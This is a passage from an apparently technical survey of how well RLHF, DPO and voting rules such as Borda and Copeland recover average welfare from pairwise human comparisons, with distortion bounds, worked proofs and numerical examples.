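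Cai and colleagues proved the results for three and four responses. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (Lin and Wang, 2026) proves the range for single winners from win rates, improving on the range of 3.1128 to 3.9312 in *Metric Distortion for Tournament Voting and Beyond* (2025). The figure of 4 comes from *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions* (2024). *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala, 2016) explains that a single-winner rule cannot do better than 5 from majority choices because it cannot distinguish three responses that beat each other in a cycle.

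The rows on pairs matter most for language models. Halpern and colleagues point out that most alignment methods use only the win rate of each pair, and that developers often break up rankings of several outputs into separate comparisons. The last two rows apply to developers who keep only the majority's choice.

Cai and colleagues use an example to show why win rates cannot guarantee a distortion below 3. Half of the people rank a response S first, the other half rank it last, and the order of the remaining responses is random. Every pair then has a win rate of 50%, so a reward model fitted to the data would score all responses equally. But the people who rank S first may be located at S, at a distance of 1 from every other response, while the rest are at a distance of ½ from every response. The average distance from people is then ¼ for S and ¾ for each other response. A rule that uses only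 win rates cannot identify S, and if there are many responses, it will almost always choose a different one. S stands out in rankings of three responses because it never comes second. A developer who asks people to rank three outputs and keeps those rankings intact could guarantee 7/3 instead of 3.

These are limits for the best possible rule, and the rule implicit in RLHF is much worse. Standard reward modelling ranks responses by Borda score, and Borda's distortion still grows with the number of responses m. Suppose that, among ten responses, 89% of people rank O first and X second, and the other 11% rank X first and O last. If developers compare each pair equally often, X has an average win rate of 90.1% and O has 89%, so X gets the highest reward. But the 89% may be located at O, at a distance of 1 from every other response, with the 11% at a distance of ½ from every response. People's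 average distance is then 0.055 from O and 0.945 from X, which is 17 times as far. With m responses, the ratio can come close to 2m − 1. Replacing each pair's win rate with the majority's choice discards information but improves the guarantee, because it turns the implicit rule into Copeland's.

### What a few comparisons allow

The table assumes that the win rate or majority choice is known for every pair. Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Metric-Distortion Bounds under Limited Information*, asked how many majority contests are needed. They studied a knockout tournament, in which the remaining responses meet in pairs and the loser of each majority vote drops out. With 1,024 responses, this takes 1,023 contests instead of the 523,776 needed for every pair. The distortion is of order log m, because the best response may lose in the first round to one that loses in the second,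 and so on, with up to ten contests separating it from the winner. With fewer than m − 1 contests, the distortion has no upper limit, because the responses fall into at least two groups with no contest between them, and one group may be arbitrarily far from everyone.

In a knockout, the whole population votes in every contest. *Metric Distortion with Elicited Pairwise Comparisons* (Ebadian, Halpern and Micha, 2024) instead studies the case where each person makes only t comparisons, with RLHF as the leading example. If questions can depend on earlier answers, the best distortion is of order m/t. If they are fixed in advance, it is of order m²/t.

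The argument for m/t relies on counting. If each person makes ten comparisons among 1,000 responses, there is a response that at most 2% of people judge. The other 98% may all love it or all hate it, and the data would not show which. Whether the rule selects that response or rejects it, the cost can be 99 times the minimum. Fixing the questions in advance is worse because there are 499,500 pairs, so some pair goes to at most 0.002% of people. If those two responses beat all the others and the rule chooses the wrong one, the cost can be about 100,000 times the minimum.

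This worst case allows the people who did not judge a pair to disagree with those who did. If developers assign pairs at random and collect many answers for each, the sample's win rates will be close to the population's, and the constant bounds in the table apply approximately. Anagnostides and colleagues prove a similar result for full rankings: a random sample of order log m is enough for a distortion only slightly above 5 with 99% probability, however large the population. But nobody can collect answers about every pair of responses a language model might give. Ebadian, Halpern and Micha call bounded distortion "hopeless" when some options will never appear in any comparison. They suggest assuming more structure, such as a small number of features, or asking more informative questions.

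### Do judgments of AI responses fit in a common space?

The assumption places no limits on rankings, because any set of rankings fits some arrangement of points. It limits how strongly people can disagree. For any two people u and v and any two responses x and y, their costs must satisfy

d(u, y) ≤ d(u, x) + d(v, x) + d(v, y).

If two people both have a cost of 0.1 for x, their costs for any other response can differ by at most 0.2. Suppose x is an answer in English and y is the same answer in Spanish. A bilingual person may be happy with both and have a cost of 0.1 for each. Someone who reads only English may also have a cost of 0.1 for x, but the inequality then limits their cost for y to 0.3, even though y is useless to them. One person with low costs for both responses thus limits how much anyone else's costs for the two can differ.

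The assumption is more plausible when people disagree about where a response should fall on a shared scale, such as how formal, detailed or politically left-leaning it should be. Someone who is happy with two answers on such a scale must be close to both, so the answers are similar. Ebadian, Halpern and Micha give a related argument for RLHF. If each person's reward is a concave function of a response's features, so that each extra amount of a feature adds less, it's natural to assume that the person has an ideal point and prefers responses near it. They also cite Polis, a platform for collecting public opinion, which maps users and comments into a common space. But people can have ideal points without fitting in a common space. Two people may want the same short, accurate answer, yet one would rather give up brevity and the other accuracy. If both are at distance zero from the ideal answer,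 they must be at the same point, and so equally far from every other response.

Cai and colleagues defend the framework without claiming that it describes people accurately. Because a rule with low metric distortion must do well in every space that fits the rankings, they take low distortion as evidence that the rule behaves reasonably. This is a fair reason to prefer Copeland to Borda, or to keep rankings of three responses intact, but a weaker reason to trust the numerical bounds. If no cost in the population is more than three times any other, the inequality above always holds, but then every rule has a distortion of at most 3, even one that ignores the data. A guarantee of 3 is therefore informative only when costs vary more than that, and then the assumption can fail.

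Measuring costs instead of utilities also makes the ratios look better. If each of the 99 people who ranked X second cares only about their favourite, and cost is defined as 1 minus utility, the costs fit a common space. X then has an average cost of 1 and each favourite has an average cost of 2/3, a ratio of only 1.5, yet the average welfare of X is 0. Likewise, if the best response has an average cost of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, a guarantee of at most 3 times that cost permits any outcome, because the limit of 1.2 is above the maximum possible cost. Metric bounds therefore do not carry over to the welfare ratios used for RLHF.

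Shah warns that rules designed for the metric model can do badly in the unit-sum model, and vice versa. A developer who is unsure which model applies could use the rule from Gkatzelis and colleagues that first removes responses few people rank first. If Plurality Veto then chooses among the remaining responses, the rule's metric distortion can be as close to 9 as desired, and it keeps its order m² guarantee on the unit-sum scale.

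## Can noise in people's choices reveal how much they care?

The common-space assumption lowers distortion by restricting how strongly people can disagree. Gölz and colleagues instead use the errors in people's answers. In their model, people answer more consistently the more they care, so a response's win rate depends on the strength of people's preferences as well as on how many prefer it.

In the earlier vote that A won by 51 to 49, the larger group preferred A by only 0.1, while the smaller group preferred B by 0.8. Suppose the same people choose with an inverse temperature of β = 5. Someone in the larger group then picks A 62% of the time, and someone in the smaller group picks B 98% of the time. A wins only 0.51 × 0.62 + 0.49 × 0.02 = 33% of comparisons, so B, the better response, wins the majority. A wins a majority only if β is above about 39, where someone in the larger group mistakenly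 picks B less than 2% of the time.

### When vote counts measure welfare exactly

In a simpler setting, randomness can remove almost all of the welfare loss. *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010) presents a voting method for cooperating machines, such as Mars rovers, that can calculate their utilities but have little bandwidth for sending them. Each machine's utilities sum to 1. It votes for a single option, picking each option with probability equal to its utility for that option.

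The expected number of votes for x is therefore the sum of the utilities for x. Suppose that 51 machines value A and B at 0.5 each, and 49 value B at 1 and A at 0. A's expected share of the votes is 25.5% and B's is 74.5%, which equal their average welfares. If every machine voted for its favourite instead, the 51 indifferent machines might all choose A, and A would win.

Actual vote counts vary around their expected values, so the guarantee depends on the number of voters. For n voters and m options, Caragiannis and Procaccia prove that the distortion is at most 1/(1 − 4√(m ln n / n)), as long as 4√(m ln n / n) is below 1. With ten options, the bound is 1.16 for 100,000 voters and 1.05 for a million. They also prove that any way of turning utilities into a single vote without randomness has a distortion of at least order m².

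The machines are designed to randomise in exactly the right proportions. People comparing two answers don't randomise deliberately, but their ordinary inconsistency may have a similar effect.

### What the logistic curve spoils

The voting method works because the probability of a vote is a linear function of utility, so averaging the probabilities over all voters gives average welfare. If the probability of preferring x to y were also linear in u(x) − u(y), comparisons would work the same way, and a win rate above 50% for x would always mean that x had higher average welfare than y. But the logistic function flattens at larger differences, as these figures for β = 5 show.

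| Difference in utility | Chance of picking the better response | Percentage points above 50, per 0.1 of difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51.2% | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 92.4% | 8.5 |
| 1 | 99.3% | 4.9 |

A person whose values for two options differ by 1 cares ten times as much as a person whose values differ by 0.1, but moves the win rate only four times as far. Many mild preferences can therefore outweigh a few strong ones that matter more in total. Suppose 20% of people value x at 1 and y at 0, while 80% value x at 0 and y at 0.15. Average welfare is 0.2 for x and 0.12 for y, yet y wins 54% of comparisons.

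Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, describe the problem in terms of averages. If D is the utility difference between two responses for a randomly chosen person, asking many people to compare the responses once each reveals the average of σ(βD). A developer who wants to maximise welfare needs the average of D, and the two averages can favour different responses. Halpern and colleagues note that this problem arises whenever the function that turns utility differences into probabilities is not linear, even with only two responses.

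Collecting comparisons from more people does not help, because the win rates can be exactly right and still favour the worse response. Knowing β does not help either. Earlier work found that the best policy cannot be determined if the developer does not know how people make errors. Gölz and colleagues show that it can remain unknown even when the developer does know, because people's utilities differ.

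Many answers from the same person would solve the problem, since a Bradley–Terry model fitted to that person's choices would recover their utility differences. But platforms often have only a few answers from each person. In an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two language models, Aiyer and Shao count 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

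### Bounding the curve with two straight lines

Although win rates do not determine average welfare, they do constrain it. Write p(x ≻ y) for the win rate of x against y, and let

L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

L is the slope of the logistic function at 0, where it is steepest. ℓ is the slope of the straight line that joins the curve's points at 0 and β. No comparison falls outside the range from −β to β, because two utilities between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1. The *linearisation lemma*, which Gölz and colleagues use to prove their upper bounds, states that

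β(ℓW(x) − LW(y)) ≤ p(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ β(LW(x) − ℓW(y)).

The proof starts with the right-hand inequality for one person. Let t = β(u(x) − u(y)), so the person prefers x to y with probability σ(t).

1. If t is positive or zero, the curve bends downwards and lies below its tangent at 0. Therefore σ(t) − ½ ≤ Lt.
2. If t is negative, the curve bends upwards and lies below the straight line that joins its points at −β and 0. By symmetry that line also has slope ℓ, so σ(t) − ½ ≤ ℓt.
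3. Utilities are never negative, and L is at least as large as ℓ. Replacing L by ℓ in front of u(y), or ℓ by L in front of u(x), can therefore only raise the bound. Both cases give σ(t) − ½ ≤ β(Lu(x) − ℓu(y)).
4. This inequality is linear in the utilities, so averaging it over the population replaces u(x) and u(y) with W(x) and W(y). The left side becomes p(x ≻ y) − ½.
5. Swapping x and y, and using p(y ≻ x) = 1 − p(x ≻ y), gives the left-hand inequality.

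Now suppose that x wins at least half of its comparisons with y. The right-hand inequality then requires LW(x) − ℓW(y) to be at least 0, so W(y) is at most L/ℓ times W(x). This ratio is

D(β) = L/ℓ = (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

A response that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other response therefore has at least 1/D(β) of the best available welfare. Without noise, even winning every comparison by 66 to 33 did not guarantee any fraction of that welfare. If majority preferences form a cycle, there may be no such response, but Gölz and colleagues prove that a maximal lottery has the same guarantee.

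| β | Chance of picking the better response if utilities differ by 0.1 | Same, if they differ by 1 | D(β) | Guaranteed share of the best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 55% | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 62% | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 73% | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee D(β) depends on how consistently people choose, not on the number of responses. With exact rankings of m responses, by contrast, even the best lottery rule can lose a factor of order √m in welfare. When people choose very consistently (large β), D(β) is close to β/2, so it grows without limit as their errors disappear.

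The guarantee is best when people are least reliable, because for small β the logistic function is nearly straight over the range that matters, so win rates closely follow average welfare. But D(β) assumes unlimited comparisons, and noisier choices take more comparisons to average out. Suppose everyone values x at 0.1 more than y. At β = 2, x wins 55% of comparisons, and 100 comparisons bring the standard error down to 5 points, the size of x's lead over 50%. At β = 0.1, x wins only 50.25%, and it takes 40,000 comparisons to bring the standard error down to the size of x's lead. At β = 0, every answer is a coin flip, so more data doesn't help.

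The guarantee also depends on everyone having the same β. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the utility difference, so a careful annotator with β = 10 and a difference of 0.1 is as likely to pick either option as a careless one with β = 2 and a difference of 0.5. If some people are more careful than others, their mild preferences look like strong ones, and win rates give them extra weight. Using consistency to measure how much people care is reasonable only if they do not differ much in attention or expertise.

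### Why no rule can do better from one comparison per person

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below D(β). Their proof constructs a population in which one response is much better than the rest but every win rate is 50%. For β = 5, it could look like this:

- 2.47% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0;
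- 97.53% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01.

The small group picks a over another response 99.3% of the time, which raises a's win rate by 0.0247 × 49.3 = 1.22 percentage points. The large group picks the other response over a 51.2% of the time, which lowers a's win rate by 0.9753 × 1.25 = 1.22 points. The two effects cancel, so a wins exactly half of its comparisons. The other responses also tie with one another, because everyone values them equally.

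Every answer is therefore a fair coin flip, whichever response is a. If there are 1,000 responses, any rule must give at least one of them a probability of 1/1,000 or less, and that one may be a. The average welfare is 0.0247 for a and 0.00975 for each of the others. Their ratio is 2.53, which matches D(5) to two decimal places.

The general argument replaces these numbers with a share q of people who value a at 1, and a utility ε that everyone else gets from the other responses. All win rates are 50% when

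q(σ(β) − ½) = (1 − q)(σ(βε) − ½).

Since a has an average welfare of q and any other response b has (1 − q)ε, the ratio is

W(a)/W(b) = (σ(βε) − ½) / (ε(σ(β) − ½)).

As ε approaches 0, σ(βε) − ½ is approximately βε/4, and the ratio approaches (β/4)/(σ(β) − ½), which is D(β). If a rule picks a with probability at most 1/m, its average welfare is at most W(a)/m + W(b). The first term becomes negligible as the number of responses grows, so the rule's distortion is at least D(β) in the limit. With only two responses, a coin toss would pick a with probability ½, and in the population above it would lose a factor of only 1.43.

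The ratio falls only slightly when more welfare is at stake. In this population, even the best response is worth only 0.0247 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε is 0.2 and β is still 5, the small group grows to 32% of people. The average welfare is then 0.319 for a and 0.136 for the others, a ratio of 2.34, and the data are still coin flips.

The ratio is more sensitive to where zero lies on the utility scale. Suppose that in the first population the 97.53% value a at 0.1 instead of 0, and the other responses at 0.11 instead of 0.01. The differences in value between responses stay the same, so people choose between them as before, but the ratio drops from 2.53 to 1.14. The worst case therefore requires that most people get almost nothing from any response. That may be true when a language model answers a question mostly badly, but it is less plausible when every candidate response is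 competent.

### What a second answer changes

The proof fails if each person makes two or more comparisons, because the pattern in one person's answers can distinguish a from the other responses. Suppose someone from the first population compares a with two other responses, and their errors are independent. Members of the small group nearly always pick a twice, and members of the large group are slightly more likely to reject it each time, so a wins both comparisons or loses both 51.2% of the time. For any other response the figure is exactly 50%. With enough data, a rule that uses such patterns could identify a.

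Gölz and colleagues recover the lower bound for rules that give any *Condorcet loser* a probability of at most 1/m. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses a majority contest against every other response. Borda's rule and maximal lotteries both satisfy this condition. Most voting theorists would want any rule to satisfy it, since it seems perverse to favour a response that loses every majority contest.

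A rule that meets the condition may have to reject the best response nearly every time, however many comparisons each person makes. If the large group values the other responses at 0.0101 instead of 0.01, response a loses to each of them by about 49.99% to 50.01%, and in a large enough sample it becomes the Condorcet loser. Its average welfare is still 2.5 times that of any other response. Gölz and colleagues note that the opposite condition, giving nearly all the probability to a response that beats every other, leads to the same bound. The proof for that condition raises the utility of only one of the other responses, so that it narrowly beats all the rest.

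The lower bound for several answers per person therefore applies to conventional voting rules, not to the information in the data. Gölz and colleagues call a rule that uses the pattern of individual answers "arguably unnatural", but a developer who cares about average welfare has reason to consider one. Aiyer and Shao show that asking each person the same question repeatedly can recover the ranking by average welfare, if the person's errors are independent each time.

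### Noisy choices in a common space

Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024) had already added noise to the metric setting in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*. They use the *Plackett–Luce model*, in which a person fills in a ranking from the top, picking each response from those remaining with probability proportional to its strength. Here, a response's strength is 1/distance^θ, so a larger θ means fewer errors. With θ = 2, someone who is twice as far from y as from x ranks x above y 80% of the time.

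The noise changes which rules have the best guarantees. The table compares error-free rankings with noisy rankings at θ = 2, for a very large number of voters.

| Rule | Distortion without errors | Distortion with θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 5 | at most 2 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | bounded by a constant |
| Random dictator | 3 | at least 1 + √(m − 1)/2 |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | at least order m^(1/3) |
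| Plurality | 2m − 1 | order m |

Copeland's rule improves because a narrow majority now puts a tighter bound on the ratio of two responses' average distances. Without errors, a response that half of the people prefer to another can have three times the other's average distance. With θ = 2, it can have at most √2 times. The Copeland winner either beats the best response directly or beats some response that does, so its average distance is at most √2 × √2 = 2 times the minimum. With θ = 4, the same argument gives about 3.4.

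Random dictator gets worse because it relies on first choices, and a small chance of error against each of many responses adds up. Suppose 999 of 1,000 people are at the same point as response O and at a distance of 1 from the other 100 responses. The last person is 0.1 from O and 0.9 from the others. That person ranks O above any particular alternative 98.8% of the time, but with 100 alternatives, ranks one of them first 55% of the time.

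The random dictator draws this person only once in 1,000 times, but a wrong choice then puts the outcome at a distance of 1 from everyone else. The expected total distance is 0.65, which is 6.5 times the 0.1 for O. Copeland's rule would choose O, because O wins every pairwise contest by a wide margin. Plurality Veto is vulnerable for a similar reason to the random dictator, since it uses only each person's first choice and their last choice among the remaining responses.

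Goyal and Sarmasarkar argue that these results fit common intuitions about voting rules better than the error-free results do. The new results also weaken the case for choosing a rule by its error-free guarantee, since random dictator and Plurality Veto both beat Copeland on that measure. For developers, they imply that errors do less harm to pairwise contests than to first choices when there are many responses.

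In Goyal and Sarmasarkar's model, a person's choices depend on the ratio of their distances to the two responses, so multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change how consistently they choose. Someone at distances of 0.001 and 0.002 is just as consistent as someone at distances of 1 and 2, although the second person has 1,000 times as much at stake. Because the noise reveals only relative preferences, the triangle inequality is still needed to limit how much one person's loss can exceed another's. In the Bradley–Terry model of Gölz and colleagues, consistency depends on the absolute difference in utility, which is why D(β) needs no common space.

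## How much can RLHF lose when the model is free to move?

With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below D(β), and RLHF cannot guarantee even D(β). The simplest case is a model that can move any distance from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues start there because it shows whether training pushes the model towards higher average welfare at all. This case also covers KL limits that are too loose to matter. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that a limit has no effect once it reaches ln(1/p), where p is the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response. If p is one in a million, ln(1/p) is about 13.8.

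### Why RLHF and DPO pick the Borda winner

Fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score, as a short calculation confirms. Suppose developers draw both responses in each comparison independently from a distribution μ. The Borda score of x is then

B(x) = Σ_y μ(y) p(x ≻ y),

where a response ties with itself. With unlimited data, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to r(x) is proportional to

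Σ_y μ(y) [p(x ≻ y) − σ(r(x) − r(y))].

It must be zero at the maximum, so B(x) = Σ_y μ(y) σ(r(x) − r(y)), which is higher exactly when r(x) is higher.

As the weight of the KL penalty approaches zero, RLHF moves all the probability to the response with the highest reward, which is the Borda winner. DPO optimises the same objective, so it selects the same response. Gölz and colleagues add that IPO, a variant that optimises average win rates directly, gives the same result as RLHF when there is no KL limit. Without a KL penalty, all three methods therefore have the same distortion as Borda's rule.

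### Two upper bounds

Let w be the Borda winner, x* the response with the highest average welfare, and W(μ) the average welfare of a response drawn from μ. The Borda score of w is at least that of x*, and it is also at least ½ because Borda scores average ½ over responses drawn from μ.

Gölz and colleagues combine these two facts with the linearisation lemma and its two slopes, L and ℓ, whose ratio L/ℓ is D(β).

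1. Applying the lemma to w against each opponent and averaging gives B(w) − ½ ≤ β(LW(w) − ℓW(μ)).
2. Doing the same for x*, with the lemma's lower bound, gives B(x*) − ½ ≥ β(ℓW(x*) − LW(μ)).
3. Since B(w) ≥ B(x*), it follows that LW(w) + (L − ℓ)W(μ) ≥ ℓW(x*).
4. Since B(w) ≥ ½, step 1 also gives W(μ) ≤ D(β)W(w).
5. Putting this into step 3 gives (L²/ℓ)W(w) ≥ ℓW(x*), so W(x*) is at most D(β)² times W(w).

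For large β, this bound is about β²/4. Alipour and Goyal replaced it with 2D(β), which is only about β. Their proof compares both w and x* with an imaginary response that is worth nothing to anyone and has Borda score B₀.

1. Raising a response's utility from 0 to u(w) increases a person's chance of choosing it by at most βLu(w), because the logistic curve is nowhere steeper than at 0. Therefore B(w) ≤ B₀ + βLW(w).
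2. Against an opponent y, a person is more likely to choose x* than to choose the worthless response, by at least βℓ(u(x*) − u(y)). This is immediate if x* is worth no more than y, since the bound is then zero or negative. Otherwise the worthless response has at most an even chance, and the chance for x* is at least ½ + βℓ(u(x*) − u(y)). Averaging gives B(x*) ≥ B₀ + βℓ(W(x*) − W(μ)).
3. Since B(w) ≥ B(x*), B₀ cancels and W(x*) − W(μ) ≤ D(β)W(w).
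4. The worthless response's chance against y is at most ½ − βℓu(y), so B₀ ≤ ½ − βℓW(μ). Since B(w) ≥ ½, step 1 gives W(μ) ≤ D(β)W(w).
5. Adding the results of steps 3 and 4 gives W(x*) ≤ 2D(β)W(w).

An average opponent may be worth D(β) times as much as the winner, and the best response may exceed the average opponent by the same amount again. These losses add instead of multiplying as they did in the earlier proof.

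The quadratic bound is tighter than 2D(β) only when D(β) is below 2, which means β below about 3.8. The survey by Halpern and colleagues gives only the quadratic bound, although it came out four months after Alipour and Goyal's paper.

Alipour and Goyal assume that people rank every response, so each response is compared with every other equally often. They remark that unequal sampling makes no difference. The steps above confirm this, because each inequality holds for every opponent separately and so still holds when averaged with any weights μ. But every response must have some chance of appearing in a comparison, so the bound doesn't cover an excellent response that nobody sees. The finite-data bound of Gölz and colleagues doesn't cover this case either, and its error term shrinks as the number of people grows but increases as the rarest response becomes rarer.

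### A population where RLHF does worse than it has to

Gölz and colleagues use a population with three kinds of response to show that Borda's distortion exceeds D(β). In a version with round numbers, for β = 5, the 50 responses are A, C and 48 wordings of a third answer, B. Everyone values all the wordings of B equally.

- 19% of people value A at 0.6, B at 1 and C at 0;
- 14% value A at 1, B at 0 and C at 0.1;
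- 67% value A and B at 0 and C at 0.1.

The average welfare is 0.254 for A, 0.19 for B and 0.081 for C. A beats C in 57.2% of comparisons, C beats each wording of B in 50.5%, and each wording of B beats A in 50.3%.

Of A's 49 opponents, 48 are wordings of B, and the same is true of C. If developers compare every pair equally often, the average win rates of A and C therefore depend mostly on how they do against B. C's average win rate is 50.4%, B's is 50.0% and A's is 49.8%, so RLHF picks C, which is worth less than a third as much as A. If the developers had kept only one wording of B, A would have had the highest average win rate, at 53.5%, and RLHF would have picked it.

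Two separate errors produce this loss. C beats B although B is worth 2.3 times as much, because most of B's value goes to a small group whose strong preference moves the win rate too little. B beats A although A is worth 1.3 times as much. The 19% who prefer B to A value it only 0.4 more but still choose it 88% of the time, and the 14% who prefer A by a full point are slightly too few to outweigh them. Comparisons between A and C would show the mistake if they were more common, but they are too rare to affect the scores.

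Halpern and colleagues mention the classic criticism that Borda's rule can favour bland responses over ones that some people love and others dislike. C is bland in this sense, since it is worth a little to most people and a lot to nobody. They also describe a training method that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates. This would help here, but not if B were 48 different answers that people happened to value equally.

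For the general bound, let γ be the amount by which the first group prefers B to A, which is 0.4 in the example. As C's value shrinks towards zero and B takes up nearly all the comparisons, the ratio of A's welfare to C's approaches

D(β) · [1 − γ + (σ(βγ) − ½)/(σ(β) − ½)].

The part in brackets is greater than 1 for every γ between 0 and 1, so Borda's distortion is above D(β) at every level of noise. The table uses the smaller of the two upper bounds and the γ that makes the ratio largest.

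| β | Best possible guarantee, D(β) | RLHF's distortion is at least | RLHF's distortion is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 17.67 | 20.00 |

At β = 5, RLHF therefore guarantees between 20% and 29% of the best average welfare, while the best possible rule guarantees 39%. The difference is small when choices are noisier. At β = 1, RLHF guarantees at least 85%.

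### Why the loss is about twice the minimum when β is large

When β is large, people almost always choose the option they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly. The first group can then value A almost as much as B and still choose B nearly every time. To balance these votes, the second group must be about as large as the first. A is therefore worth nearly a full point to both groups, while B is worth a point to only one of them, so A has about twice B's welfare. Since B can have D(β) times C's welfare, A can have about 2D(β) times C's welfare.

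D(β) is close to β/2 for large β, so the ratio is close to β. Gölz and colleagues write this lower bound as (1 − o(1))β, where o(1) shrinks to zero as β grows. Alipour and Goyal's upper bound is also close to β, so the two results nearly determine Borda's distortion for large β. Its exact value for moderate β is still unknown.

This loss is still far smaller than Borda's infinite distortion under exact rankings. In the earlier example, 99 people each cared only about one of three favourites but ranked X second, so X won two-thirds of its comparisons. If the same people choose with β = 5, those who favour A choose it over X 99.3% of the time, and the others pick at random because they are indifferent between the two. X then wins only 34% of its comparisons with A, and RLHF picks one of the favourites instead.

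RLHF would choose X only if X were worth at least 0.21 to everyone. The favourites have an average welfare of 0.33, so the ratio of their welfare to X's would be at most 1.6. This bound weakens as people choose more consistently. At β = 100, X needs to be worth only 0.011, and the ratio can reach 30. Borda's infinite distortion is the limiting case, in which people always choose the option they prefer, however slight the preference.

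### When responses face different opponents

Both upper bounds assume that all responses face the same mix of opponents. If developers choose pairs in some other way, Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can be unbounded at any β.

For example, suppose developers arrange responses in a chain and compare each one only with its neighbors. Each person's values for successive responses repeat the cycle 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, and equal numbers of people are at each stage of it. From one response to the next, three-quarters of people gain 0.25 and one-quarter lose 0.75, so average welfare stays the same. But at β = 5, a gain of 0.25 raises a person's chance of choosing the later response from 50% to 78%, while a loss three times as large lowers it only to 2%. The later response therefore wins 59% of comparisons.

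Now suppose that at each step, a random 10% of the people who still benefit from the responses permanently stop benefiting. Each response still beats the one before it, so the fitted rewards rise along the whole chain. But average welfare falls to 12% of its starting value after 20 steps and to 1% after 44. Developers would see the decline if they compared the first response directly with the last, but they never make that comparison.

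These results also apply to leaderboards. LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. A model's average welfare here is the average value of its answers across users and prompts. If the site drew the two models in each comparison independently from a fixed distribution, the bounds for RLHF would carry over directly. At β = 5, the top-ranked model could have as little as 29% of the average welfare of a model ranked below it, but would always have at least 20% of the best model's. However, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of the site's votes, explains that the site chooses which models appear and changes their sampling weights as models join and leave. Models from different periods therefore face different opponents, and the 20% guarantee need not hold. The chain is an extreme case, and Gölz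 and colleagues leave open whether the site's sampling makes its rankings less accurate in practice.

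## What happens when the model must stay close to its starting point?

Developers usually limit how far a model can move from its reference policy, which, as Halpern and colleagues note, is typically a pretrained model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Without a limit, RLHF moves all the probability to the response with the highest reward, so only the top of the ranking matters. With a limit, the model may be able to give that response very little probability, and the outcome depends on how the rewards rank the responses it can still choose. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β, whereas without a limit it is at most 2D(β), or about β.

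### Limits, penalties and the benchmark

A KL limit τ requires the trained policy π to stay close enough to the starting policy π_ref that KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ τ. With a limit of log 2, about 0.69, training can raise a response's probability from 50% to 100%, but it can raise a one-in-a-million response only to about 7%.

RLHF selects the policy with the highest average reward within the limit, and its distortion is measured against the best policy within the same limit. Each method could instead be compared with the best policy that moves no farther from the reference policy than the method did. Gölz and colleagues reject this alternative because a method that returned the reference policy unchanged would be compared only with itself and would get a distortion of 1, the best possible score.

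Developers usually penalize divergence from the reference policy instead of limiting it, but the best policy under a penalty is also the best under some limit. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two responses a probability of 50%, one response has a reward 1 point higher than the other, and the penalty's weight λ is 0.5. The best policy then gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 88%, and its divergence is 0.33. Any other policy with a divergence of at most 0.33 has no larger a penalty, so if its average reward were higher, it would have been the best policy under the penalty. The 88% policy is therefore also optimal under a limit of 0.33.

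*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) bounds how far the model can move under a penalty. The trained policy must score at least as high on the penalised objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. The trained policy's divergence from the reference is therefore at most the gain in average reward divided by λ. In the example the gain is 0.38, so the divergence is at most 0.76.

Any upper bound on distortion that holds for every KL limit thus also covers training with a penalty. But the guarantee compares the trained policy only with policies that are no farther from the starting point. A developer who sets λ very high could get a ratio close to 1 with hardly any improvement.

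### How a limit makes the loss exponential

Gölz and colleagues prove the exponential result with three kinds of response, called a, b and c. The version below uses round numbers for β = 5.

- 2.5% of people value b at 1, and a and c at 0;
- 97.5% value a at 0.2, b at 0 and c at 1.

The average welfare is 0.195 for a, 0.025 for b and 0.975 for c. The reference policy splits its probability almost evenly between a and b and hardly ever gives c. With a limit of log 2 on how far it can move from the reference policy, the model can shift probability freely between a and b but can't give c often enough to raise welfare noticeably. Its best option is to give a nearly all the time, which yields 7.8 times the average welfare of giving b.

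The developers draw responses for comparison from a distribution quite different from the reference policy. Of these responses, 99.8% are c, 0.1% are a and 0.1% are b. In a million comparisons, a is compared with c about 2,000 times, b with c about 2,000 times, and a with b about twice. The rewards of a and b therefore depend almost entirely on how each does against c, and b does slightly better.

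This happens because the large group prefers c to both a and b by a wide margin, where the logistic curve is nearly flat. Its members get 0.2 more from a than from b, but they choose a over c only 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for b. Members of the small group choose a over c half of the time and b over c 99.3% of the time. This difference is large enough to put b ahead, even though the group is small.

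If c has a reward of 0, the best-fitting rewards are −3.47 for a and −3.44 for b. The table compares the win rates these rewards predict with the true ones.

| Comparison | True win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| a against c | 3.00% | 3.03% |
| b against c | 3.14% | 3.11% |
| a against b | 71.3% | 49.3% |

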